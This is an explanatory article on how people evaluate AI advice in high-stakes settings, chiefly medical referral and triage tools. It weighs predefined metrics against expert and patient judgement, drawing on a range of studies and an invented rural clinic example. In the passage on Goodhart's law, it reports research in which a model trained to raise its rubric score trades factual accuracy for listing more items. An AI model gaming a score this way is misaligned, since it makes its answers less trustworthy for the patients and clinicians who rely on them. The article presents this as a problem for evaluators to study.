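# Human evaluation of AI outputs in high-stakes decisions: when qualitative judgement should supplement predefined metrics

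## What is human evaluation of an AI system?

Human evaluation means having people judge the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to learn how good the system is. Developers, hospitals and researchers use it when they cannot simply compute the quality they care about, such as whether medical advice suits the patient or whether a legal argument holds together. The need has grown with large language models, the text-generating systems behind modern chatbots. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier language software mostly did narrow tasks with a small range of acceptable outputs. A large language model writes open-ended answers, and several quite different answers to one question may all be good.

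Much of this judging concerns decision support, in which an AI system advises the person who makes the decision. That person may decide only formally, as when an official signs whatever appears on the screen. In American medicine, the professional's role matters legally. A 2016 statute exempts some advisory software from the rules for medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software is exempt. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, one condition is that the software must let health professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

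Courts, employers and welfare agencies also use decision support, but much of the best evidence on how people judge it comes from medicine. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 medical studies and found decision support to be the most common application, at 28% of the tasks. Despite this activity, the method is not settled. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) still described understanding of how researchers carry out such evaluations as limited.

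The usual alternative is a predefined metric, a score whose calculation is fixed before anyone sees the outputs. Accuracy, for example, is the number of answers that match an answer key divided by the number of questions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies one criterion. An evaluation needs a judge, human or AI, when nobody has defined the criteria mathematically and no annotated answers exist. The paper also distinguishes annotators, who label test questions before the system answers them, from evaluators, who assess the system's outputs. A doctor who writes an answer key also uses judgement, but applies it only to the question, before seeing the system's answer.

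### An invented example: the referral adviser

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry gives nurses in rural clinics an AI adviser that recommends whether to refer a patient to hospital. The nurse types in the symptoms and gets back a recommendation, a destination and a few lines of reasoning. To test the adviser, the ministry asks doctors to mark a thousand old cases "refer" or "do not refer", then counts how often the adviser's recommendations match theirs.

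One of the cases is a two-year-old who reached the clinic at three in the afternoon, breathing fast and too weak to drink. The adviser's output is to refer the child today to the regional hospital, which has a children's ward. The doctors marked the case "refer", so the answer counts as correct. A clinician who knew the district would reject it because the regional hospital is 140 kilometres away, the only bus leaves at dawn, and the family has no car. A smaller hospital, forty minutes away by motorcycle taxi, has oxygen and a doctor on duty that night. A nurse who followed the advice would leave the child without hospital care until the next day.

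The accuracy score is calculated correctly, but the answer key leaves out travel times. The ministry could fix the test by adding them, once somebody had thought of them. Much of what people contribute when they read outputs is noticing considerations that nobody wrote down beforehand.

Real projects come close to the invented case. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a study of whether language models could help community health workers in Rwanda with referrals and management plans. *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, an audit of seven models, is based on the same concern as the invented case, that a medically plausible plan can still be less useful to a family facing practical barriers and that conventional quality metrics do not always capture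 the difference.

The most complete real counterpart is AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at primary care clinics in Kenya. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 clinics. The records dated from July to September 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-4o, a model now much outdated. The researchers report that when the advice was inappropriate, it was often because it named tests the clinics could not run or medicines missing from local lists. The physicians' counts support this only weakly. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 records but classed only 3 of those as culturally or contextually inappropriate. They classed another 54 as inappropriate medication, which may well include some cases of unavailable drugs.

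### What "qualitative" refers to

The word "qualitative" can describe what people judge or how they record the judgement, and people can record a judgement that is qualitative in the first sense as a number. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked experts to use a scale of 1 to 5 to score answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers on 11 criteria, including understanding of local context. The two best models averaged 4.49 and 4.48. One can analyse these scores statistically, but each rests on an expert's opinion about something that no formula defines.

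Written comments, interviews and case discussions are qualitative in form as well. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) identified seven such methods in studies that asked users about AI systems and their explanations. Most of these studies used interviews. Others included open questions in questionnaires or had users think aloud while using the system, and a few ran focus groups or observed people over time.

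Such material can explain the reason behind a number. The Kenyan panel flagged 50 responses for hallucination, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, and the research team then sorted the reviewers' comments. In 14 responses, the model had misidentified a drug or wrongly expanded an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC", which the clinician used to mean "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In 8 it had misinterpreted a clinical reading, for instance by flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude, and in 8 more it had contradicted the clinician's notes. The reviewers had not explained the remaining 20 well enough for the error to be identified. A developer can work on how the model handles abbreviations, but could not have identified that problem from the count of 50 alone.

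Ratings and comments are both attempts at measurement, and researchers describe them with terms from the social sciences. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the task to measuring ideology or democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. The construct is the quality one wants to measure, such as safety or empathy, as distinct from the score that represents it. A rubric is a written set of criteria that judges apply to an output, with a definition of each score. Reliability is how consistent repeated judgements of the same output are, whether by the same judge or different ones. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it.

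The validity of a score therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, surveyed clinicians who worked with AI Consult, and all of them said it improved the quality of their care. This is decent evidence that clinicians valued the tool, but weak evidence that they made fewer errors. To assess errors, the team had independent physicians rate the visits.

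### Learning about a system and stopping an error

In live review, a qualified person checks an AI recommendation in a real case before it takes effect. Human evaluation also relies on a qualified person to judge whether outputs are good, but an evaluator reads a sample of them to learn about the system, whereas a live reviewer tries to prevent an error in one case.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish between real-time and systemic forms of what they call human oversight. In their example of real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for a specific patient. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data, often over days or weeks, as when a designer watches for declining performance across many cases and eventually retrains the system.

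Suppose the nurse in the invented clinic remembers the bus and sends the child to the smaller hospital. This protects the child, but the ministry learns nothing unless somebody records what happened. An evaluator who rejects the same answer six months later cannot help that child, but may discover that one referral in twenty names an unreachable hospital. An institution therefore cannot cite its live reviewers as proof that it knows how good its system is, or treat a favourable evaluation as a safeguard for the next patient.

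Cost also keeps the two activities separate. Evaluators read samples because reading every output would be too expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid their evaluators US$9.17 per assessment. They calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

### Before release, during use and afterwards

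People judge AI advice at three points. The first is before release, when they judge test outputs that no patient depends on. The Rwandan ratings are one example. In another, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), panels of physicians rated answers to 507 written scenarios from Kenyan primary care without knowing whether a clinician or a model had produced them. A panel could discover the referral adviser's problem with the unreachable hospital at this stage, before it affects any patient, provided that someone on the panel knows the local roads.

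Human evaluation while a system is in use is called live review. A Kenyan clinician who pressed the AI Consult button received advice in a text box and kept full authority to follow or ignore it. European law will require something similar. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. The Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate.

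Later audits use human evaluation again, this time on real cases. *Article 72*, from the same European Commission edition, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. It does not require people to read the outputs, so a provider might try to comply largely with metrics. Human readers can add to what those metrics show. In the Kenyan study, the physicians judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local clinical guidelines, but found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

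In the same audit, 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations appeared wholly or partly in the clinicians' final notes, and clinicians did not act on the other 48. These figures need careful interpretation. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 cases that the panel had classed as major and found that many were judgement calls. In most, the tool had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Some of the 67 may therefore be clinicians' own mistakes that the tool failed to correct. A single evaluator had contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and follow-up found no patient who came to harm. Still, a clinician reviewing the advice live in one of those 16 clinics could not have worked out the 7.8% from a single consultation, however attentively they read it.

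### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when an error could do serious harm, the outcome is hard to reverse, and the affected person has little chance to object. *Article 7* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists similar factors that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk category, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could reach, whether those people can realistically opt out, how much power the institution holds over them, and what redress the law already offers. Under the article, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

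Canada's federal government uses a points system to measure the stakes of automated decisions. Departments that automate administrative decisions, or use software to support them, must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points and cover many factors, including how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. The resulting percentage places the system in one of four levels, with stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement at higher levels. This predefined metric is more predictable than the European Commission's approach, which requires weighing a list of criteria, but someone still had to judge how many points an irreversible decision deserves.

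Evaluations, like decisions, can be high-stakes. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* defines an evaluation's stakes by what follows if it is wrong. A poor test of marketing slogans produces some dull slogans, but a poor test of medical advice may certify a dangerous system as safe, and every clinic that trusts the certificate then makes the same mistake. The invented referral adviser is high-stakes on any of these definitions. A missed or misdirected referral can kill a child, and a night's delay can't be undone. The parents may not know that software contributed to the advice, and at a rural clinic late in the afternoon they have no one else to ask.

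## What do predefined metrics miss, and when are they enough?

The referral adviser scored a point for the sick child because the ministry's metric measured agreement with the doctors' labels, but the ministry wanted to know whether nurses could safely follow the advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats such gaps as failures of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality the test's designers meant to measure.

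Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method) from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 81% scored at least part of the answers by exact match with a reference answer, while 13% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% tested the system on a complete real-world task. These are research benchmarks, and a hospital testing one product for one job can define what it is measuring more precisely than the designer of a general reasoning test can.

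*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two checks from psychology to test whether a score measures its construct. For convergent validity, scores from different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together. For discriminant validity, they should track each other more closely than they track scores from tests of different abilities. If the ministry's safety score followed the length of the answers more closely than it followed a second safety test, the ministry would have little reason to call it a safety score.

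A poor test can also make a system look worse than it is. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, in which the system advised seeking care within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department in more than half of the emergency cases. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure in such products to the format of the test. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for models.

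### Missing and borrowed answer keys

For some questions, nobody can write a reference answer. *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, collected language models' advice on maritime and military scenarios, such as whether to engage or retreat on meeting an adversary's ship. The prompts varied in how ambiguous and how complete the information was. Annotators rated 240 outputs on five-point scales. Average ratings for plausibility and actionability were between 3.4 and 4.2, but the average for how openly an output showed its assumptions, sources or reasoning was only 2.43. An officer would often have received advice that seemed ready to use but gave little sign of what it was based on. The annotators agreed only weakly (0.04 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact averages deserve little weight.

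More often an institution can compare the output with a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on 39,375 cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, against the urgency level that an emergency physician had assigned when each patient arrived. The two best models matched that level in about 62% of cases. A hospital wants to know how urgently each patient needed care, and the physician's level is an estimate of that, made under pressure. Whenever a model and a physician disagreed, the model was marked wrong, even if the physician was wrong, so a model that judged urgency better than the physicians would lose points for it. The models date from 2025 and have since been overtaken, but the same problem would arise with any model.

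Proxies can also build in unfairness. *Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which health algorithms reproduced racial bias because they used administrative data as a proxy for patients' needs.

### Errors that fixed criteria leave out

A metric may have a sound reference and still cover only part of what it is meant to measure. The obvious remedy is to write more criteria, as medical AI testing has done. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, has rubrics that physicians wrote for each conversation, and an AI model checks every answer against them. Applying a criterion takes some judgement. But HealthBench fixes the criteria and their points before any answer exists, so its score can only reflect what somebody thought of beforehand, which is the main weakness of predefined metrics.

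*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such scores miss. The researchers took answers to medical questions from o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Two AI models decided which of 13 types of clinical error could plausibly occur in each answer, and another inserted one error without changing the rest of the text. After automatic checks on the altered text, the researchers scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and AI grader, which should have given the altered version a lower score.

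| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Altered answer scored lower | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The paper summarizes each row as the share of pairs in which the altered answer scored lower, plus half the share of ties. Random scoring would give 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.60, LiveMedBench 0.54 and HealthBench Professional 0.52.

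How often the score fell depended heavily on the type of error. On HealthBench, it fell in 73% of the cases where the inserted error told an urgent patient to wait and in about 60% of those with a wrong treatment, but in only 20% of those with a wrong dose and 16% of those with a wrong numerical threshold, such as a blood pressure target. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a good answer must send the patient to hospital, but can't list every wrong number an answer might contain. HealthBench Professional also has far fewer criteria, about two per question against eleven in HealthBench, so they cover fewer of the facts in an answer.

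A second experiment in the paper supports this explanation. The researchers used very detailed rubrics, in which 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts, to score pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. On the hardest pairs, the rubrics reached 0.79 on the same scale. Without the fact-checking criteria, the figure dropped to 0.66 and the share of ties rose from under 4% to 39%.

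Some of the ties are probably harmless. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer, and in 80% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The error might not matter much in the other 20%, but the dose and threshold errors that the rubrics often missed were among those the reviewers agreed on most strongly. The AI graders might have caused the ties instead of the rubrics, but ties were still the most common result when the team regraded a set of HealthBench pairs with two other models. The errors were artificial, and a real model may make a different mix of them.

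The researchers also tried two fixes. The first added a criterion for each known type of error. This caught 91% of the fabricated evidence in a subset of HealthBench, but the grader also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially recent ones. The second used software to check each claim against a web search. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, the software caught roughly 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the unaltered answers, and nobody verified how many of those flags were right.

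The results show that a high score on fixed criteria is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous error. This doesn't prove that a doctor would have done better, because the clinicians in the study judged how serious the errors were, which is easier than finding a wrong dose unaided in a long, fluent answer.

### Good answers and poor results in the Oxford trial

Even a complete and correct assessment of a system's answers may not predict what happens when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of everyday illness and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four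 other doctors listed the conditions that a patient ought to consider. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had one language model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

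The transcripts show that people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, well below their results with the full scenario. They offered 2.21 possible conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and participants were not very good at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

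Standard tests would not have revealed this problem. The researchers selected questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a popular medical exam benchmark, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, which did better than the real people. The simulated patients' scores were unrelated to the real participants' scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action.

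The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would benefit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. The trial, offered to 5,960 American adults, compared an ordinary chatbot with agents that lead a patient step by step through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and rated safety similarly high in all groups. Users of the agents also more often said they felt prepared, though this is only a proxy for being prepared. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people are better off with one than without.

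The user's training matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students with a language model found the right main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a sensible suggestion. A score for the model alone therefore cannot show whether a tool will help, because that depends on who uses it.

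Researchers have begun to design tests with this in mind. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a "preformulation gap" between answering a finished question and helping a patient to form one, and checks whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test ten models in six-turn conversations because some harms, such as encouraging a user's dependence, become visible only through repetition. The models avoided these harms in 53.1% of evaluations. However, the users were simulated by AI, and the Oxford results are a reason to confirm such findings with real people.

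### When the score becomes the goal

Testing can also change the system. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators who confuse a metric with the quality it stands for can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate, and they quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers now use rubric scores to train models as well as to test them. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues showing that a model trained to raise its rubric score can trade factual accuracy for completeness. This might happen when a rubric gives points for each item an answer mentions but has no criterion for most false statements. The model can then raise its score by mentioning more, even if some of it is wrong, and its answers become less trustworthy.

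### What clinicians and developers look for

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) partly explains why metrics dominate the information that comes with AI products despite these weaknesses. Mingels and Penders reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics, and the developers among them judged a system's worth largely by those metrics. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines. They valued a system when it gave them new information that suited the case in front of them. They also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an error or an uncertain result.

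Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these views are, and a clinician who prefers useful advice still needs it to be correct. But the interviews suggest that a developer can answer every question other developers would ask without answering the clinicians' questions. Patients may have further questions. Balloli and colleagues held focus groups with 24 people in Michigan, including pregnant women, new mothers, clinicians and doulas, about an AI tool for answering questions on pregnancy. Participants wanted information they could act on in their own circumstances, a way to see where it came from, and recourse when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that accuracy was necessary but not sufficient.

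### The case for fixed rules

Psychologists have studied a closely related question for seventy years, and their results give reason for caution about replacing metrics with expert judgement. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, a later paper by Grove and Meehl, defines the clinical method as a person thinking the case over, perhaps in discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as using an equation or another fixed procedure to produce the answer. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, he had already concluded in 1954 that the literature strongly favoured the statistical, or mechanical, approach.

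Later evidence supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on human health and behaviour, found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average and, depending on the analysis, substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a summary in which no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which drew on 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods only "somewhat" more accurate.

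In many of these comparisons, experts and formulas performed about equally well. That favours the formula, because it costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and is open to anyone's inspection. Paying a panel of experts to do what a formula does equally well wastes their time. If experts are no better than a simple rule at predicting how a patient will fare, it is also fair to ask whether to trust their opinion of an AI system's advice to that patient.

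Meehl did allow an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but a psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg. The psychologist should overrule the formula because, as the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* explains, the broken leg is an objective fact that can be established with high accuracy and is closely tied to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals seldom have such clear evidence, and so can seldom justify setting aside a valid mechanical prediction.

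The bus in the referral example is a broken-leg fact. Anyone can look up when it leaves, and a child whose family has no other transport will not reach the regional hospital that day. A nurse's feeling that the mother seems anxious by temperament would not count as a broken-leg fact. It is hard to say how often such facts bear on AI advice. The Kenyan reviewers' very low count of contextually inappropriate advice suggests that they are rare, though that count may be too low.

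### How far the evidence on prediction reaches

Studies in Meehl's tradition compare experts with formulas by checking both against a recorded outcome, such as whether a patient relapsed. Much human evaluation of AI has no such record. Nobody later observes whether an explanation was clear or a legal argument was sound, and a referral plan that the family never followed has no result to check. The 136 studies do not show that a formula would beat the experts on these questions, since a formula can't be fitted or tested without an outcome.

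This limits the evidence against experts without providing any in their favour. People who were overconfident when their judgements could be checked against the record are unlikely to become reliable when they can't be checked. Meehl's work suggests that experts' ratings need testing in some other way before anyone relies on them.

The mechanical method can also use human judgements as inputs. The research compares ways of combining information, and Grove and Meehl list interviewers' ratings among the data that a formula may combine. An institution could ask clinicians to judge separately whether a referral is urgent enough, whether the family can reach the hospital and whether the dose is right, and then apply a fixed rule to their answers. Clinicians would still make the observations but would not have to weigh them together, which is where Meehl's evidence against human judgement is strongest.

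Sometimes an outcome is missing only because nobody recorded it. The ministry could have clinics log whether each child reached a hospital and how long it took. Arrival within a set number of hours could then serve as a metric, and the ministry would need fewer people to check outputs for hospitals that children can't reach.

### When a metric is enough

A metric can be enough on its own when somebody records the outcome that matters and the system's advice does not influence that record. If doctors admit patients because the software told them to, the admissions will seem to confirm the software's advice. The output should also be narrow, such as a number or a category, because free text can contain errors, such as a wrong dose, that no criterion covers. Where people act on the output, the score must measure the results after they act, using test users similar to those who will use the tool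 in practice. The institution also has to decide in advance how much each kind of error matters, because plain accuracy gives equal weight to a missed emergency and an unnecessary journey. Finally, the developer must not have been able to train on the test cases.

Suppose the health ministry buys a second piece of software to forecast how many oxygen cylinders each clinic will use in the coming week. The clinics already count the cylinders they use, so the ministry can compare each forecast with the count, penalising a shortfall more heavily than a surplus and testing only on weeks after the software was delivered. A panel of doctors reading the forecasts would add nothing. The ministry should still ask someone who knows the clinics how they keep their records. A clinic that runs out of oxygen on Wednesday will report low use for that week, and software that predicts this figure perfectly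 will leave the clinic short again.

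## Who should judge, and what should they be asked?

The ministry can check its oxygen forecasts by counting cylinders, but it needs people to read the referral adviser's outputs to find out whether the advice is sound. It must first decide what exactly these people will judge, which cases they will see, who they will be and how to word the questions, because what it learns depends on these choices.

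### Defining the construct and choosing the cases

The question "Is the adviser any good?" is too vague to answer consistently. Tam and colleagues propose a procedure called QUEST, which starts from the system's goals, its tasks, the people who use it or are affected by it, and the criteria for success. They recommend a separate plan for each use, even when one model serves several. The ministry might choose to assess whether a nurse who follows the advice will get the patient to suitable care in time. This definition includes travel, so nobody can later dismiss it as a side issue.

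Many researchers are loose about what they ask judges to rate. In the 71 health care studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, "usefulness" had such different meanings that the reviewers classed it as relevance in some studies and as completeness or clarity in others. Five studies did not define the qualities they rated. Only eight considered whether an answer suited the user's circumstances, and of the 26 studies on clinical work, only two had judges rate potential harm.

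For decision support, Tam and colleagues recommend a sample of at least 130 outputs. This is the 75th percentile of the sample sizes in their review, so it reflects past practice rather than the number needed for a sound conclusion. The median decision-support study had judges rate only 22 outputs. If one in twenty of the adviser's outputs names an unreachable hospital, a random sample of 22 has about a 32% chance of including none of those outputs (0.95^22). With 130 outputs, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but a fault that occurs in one output in 500 would still be absent from about 77% of samples that size. The ministry should therefore add cases from remote clinics and cases of dangerous illness. It should report these separately, because including them in the average would misstate the adviser's overall performance.

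Menon and colleagues planned for 800 consultations in their Rwandan study so that they could detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points in the appropriateness of referrals. Their choice of cases is more limiting. The protocol excludes emergencies and patients who are unable or unwilling to attend a health centre if referred, probably because the researchers need consent and follow-up. But the invented two-year-old would not qualify, and the study cannot show how well the model advises families who are unable to travel.

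### Choosing the judges

Tam and colleagues recommend six evaluators for clinical applications. The median decision-support study in their review had two, the fewest of any application, possibly because qualified people are expensive and hard to recruit. In the newer review, 47 of the 71 studies had panels of five or fewer, including 22 with only one or two judges. In 51 studies, all the judges were clinicians from a single specialty.

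One unusually strict marker can decide the result on a panel of two. A larger panel reduces that risk, but if its members all have the same background, they may all lack the same knowledge. Five paediatricians can agree that the child needs oxygen tonight without any of them knowing which hospital has it. The ministry would do better with two paediatricians, two nurses from rural clinics and someone who arranges patient transport.

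In QUEST's worked example of an emergency triage tool, three physicians and three nurses judge the model's outputs. A separate group of triage experts decides each case without relying on the model's output. The judges compare the model's output with their own assessments and with the experts' decisions.

Judges also need to be qualified for the particular question. Yang and colleagues cite four studies whose judges were not well suited to the question, including some where clinicians rated how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would be for patients. They don't estimate how common the problem is. A doctor can recognise jargon, but is badly placed to predict whether a worried parent will understand a term the doctor has used for years.

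### When the people affected should judge

The obvious alternative is to ask patients. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about a rare autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Three specialists, who did not know which model wrote each answer, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest marks for accuracy and safety. Ten hospital patients then put their own questions to the three best models and were most satisfied with Qwen 3.5 Plus.

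The patients partly agreed with the specialists, who had rated Qwen highest for completeness and for "humanity", meaning attention to a patient's feelings and dignity. In the specialists' round, Qwen's answers were about twice as long as Gemini's. Ten patients are too few to show whether tone, thoroughness or length explains their preference. They were also unlikely to notice a subtle medical error, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of safety. The researchers sensibly addressed that risk by having clinicians check every answer before a patient saw it.

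People should judge what they know at first hand. Parents can say whether the advice was understandable, whether the family can pay for a motorcycle taxi, and who would look after the other children, but not whether fast breathing in a two-year-old points to pneumonia. Parents should help evaluate the referral adviser because they have to carry out the plan, even though only the nurse reads the output. QUEST's example of a tool that summarises clinical notes leaves patients off the panel because only clinicians use the tool, and the same reasoning would exclude parents here.

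Studies with defendants or job applicants as judges are hard to find, but the same principle should apply to them. A defendant may notice that a risk assessment relies on another person's conviction, or that a proposed reporting time clashes with a night shift. A rejected applicant may see that the software overlooked a qualification. Both have a strong interest in the result, so their answers about whether the recommendation was right would mostly reflect whether it favoured them. It is more useful to ask whether the facts are correct, whether they understand the explanation and whether they could do what the recommendation requires. An institution can also use closed cases, so that nobody has a reason to slant their answers, and include people who received favourable recommendations.

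Affected people can also help decide what to measure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues observe that people with relevant experience often lack the technical skills to build a test, and people with those skills may not know which effects matter. But wider participation also brings disputes, because one group may reject another's criteria.

### Five forms of question

Yang and colleagues report which forms of question researchers use but not which work best, so the case for each form rests largely on reasoning. The most common form is the five-point scale, which 24 of the 71 studies used. A scale captures degree, and its results are easy to compare between systems, but an average can hide a dangerous output. Ten outputs average 4.6 if six score 5 and four score 4, but also if nine score 5 and one scores 1, and the output that scored 1 might be advice to send home a child with pneumonia. Some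 of the reviewed studies also reported that judges struggle to tell neighbouring scores apart. Describing every score in words, with an example, should help.

Yes/no criteria written for each case show exactly what an answer lacks. Breaking a judgement into small parts may also make judges more consistent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading open-text legal answers, lists a study in which legal experts agreed more closely about correctness when they judged an answer's separate legal points (0.88, against 0.77 otherwise). But experts must write new criteria for every case, a near miss counts the same as a complete failure, and the criteria can leave out the error that matters.

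In a side-by-side comparison, judges see two answers and choose the better one. This suits a buyer who must pick between two products, and judges don't have to decide what a score of 3 means. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), law professors who compared answers about contract law generally preferred AI answers to those written by other law professors. These preferences don't show how many of the winning answers would have misled a client, because both answers in a pair may be unacceptable, or the judge may have liked the longer one.

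Open comments can reveal problems that nobody listed in advance. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes an exploratory evaluation in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents supplied to it. Problems appeared in 66% of the answers. Some answers invented citations or misdescribed their sources, others missed nuances of the legal context, and others were incomplete, wordy or off the point. Each of these problems needs a different fix. Comments are less reliable for counting problems, since a judge who doesn't mention a fault may have missed it or thought it trivial.

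Interviews and think-aloud sessions can show how people use an output. A nurse might read the destination, skip the reasoning and phone the hospital to see if anyone answers, and a rating form would not capture this. Such sessions take a lot of time for a few participants, and people may read more carefully than usual when they know someone is listening. The sessions are probably most valuable early, when the evaluators are still deciding what to put on the form.

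These forms can also be combined. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a system that gives reviewers a list of individual facts to help them compare two summaries. The ministry could use yes/no criteria for the dangers it knows about and then ask, "What, if anything, would stop you from following this advice?"

### One criterion, written badly and well

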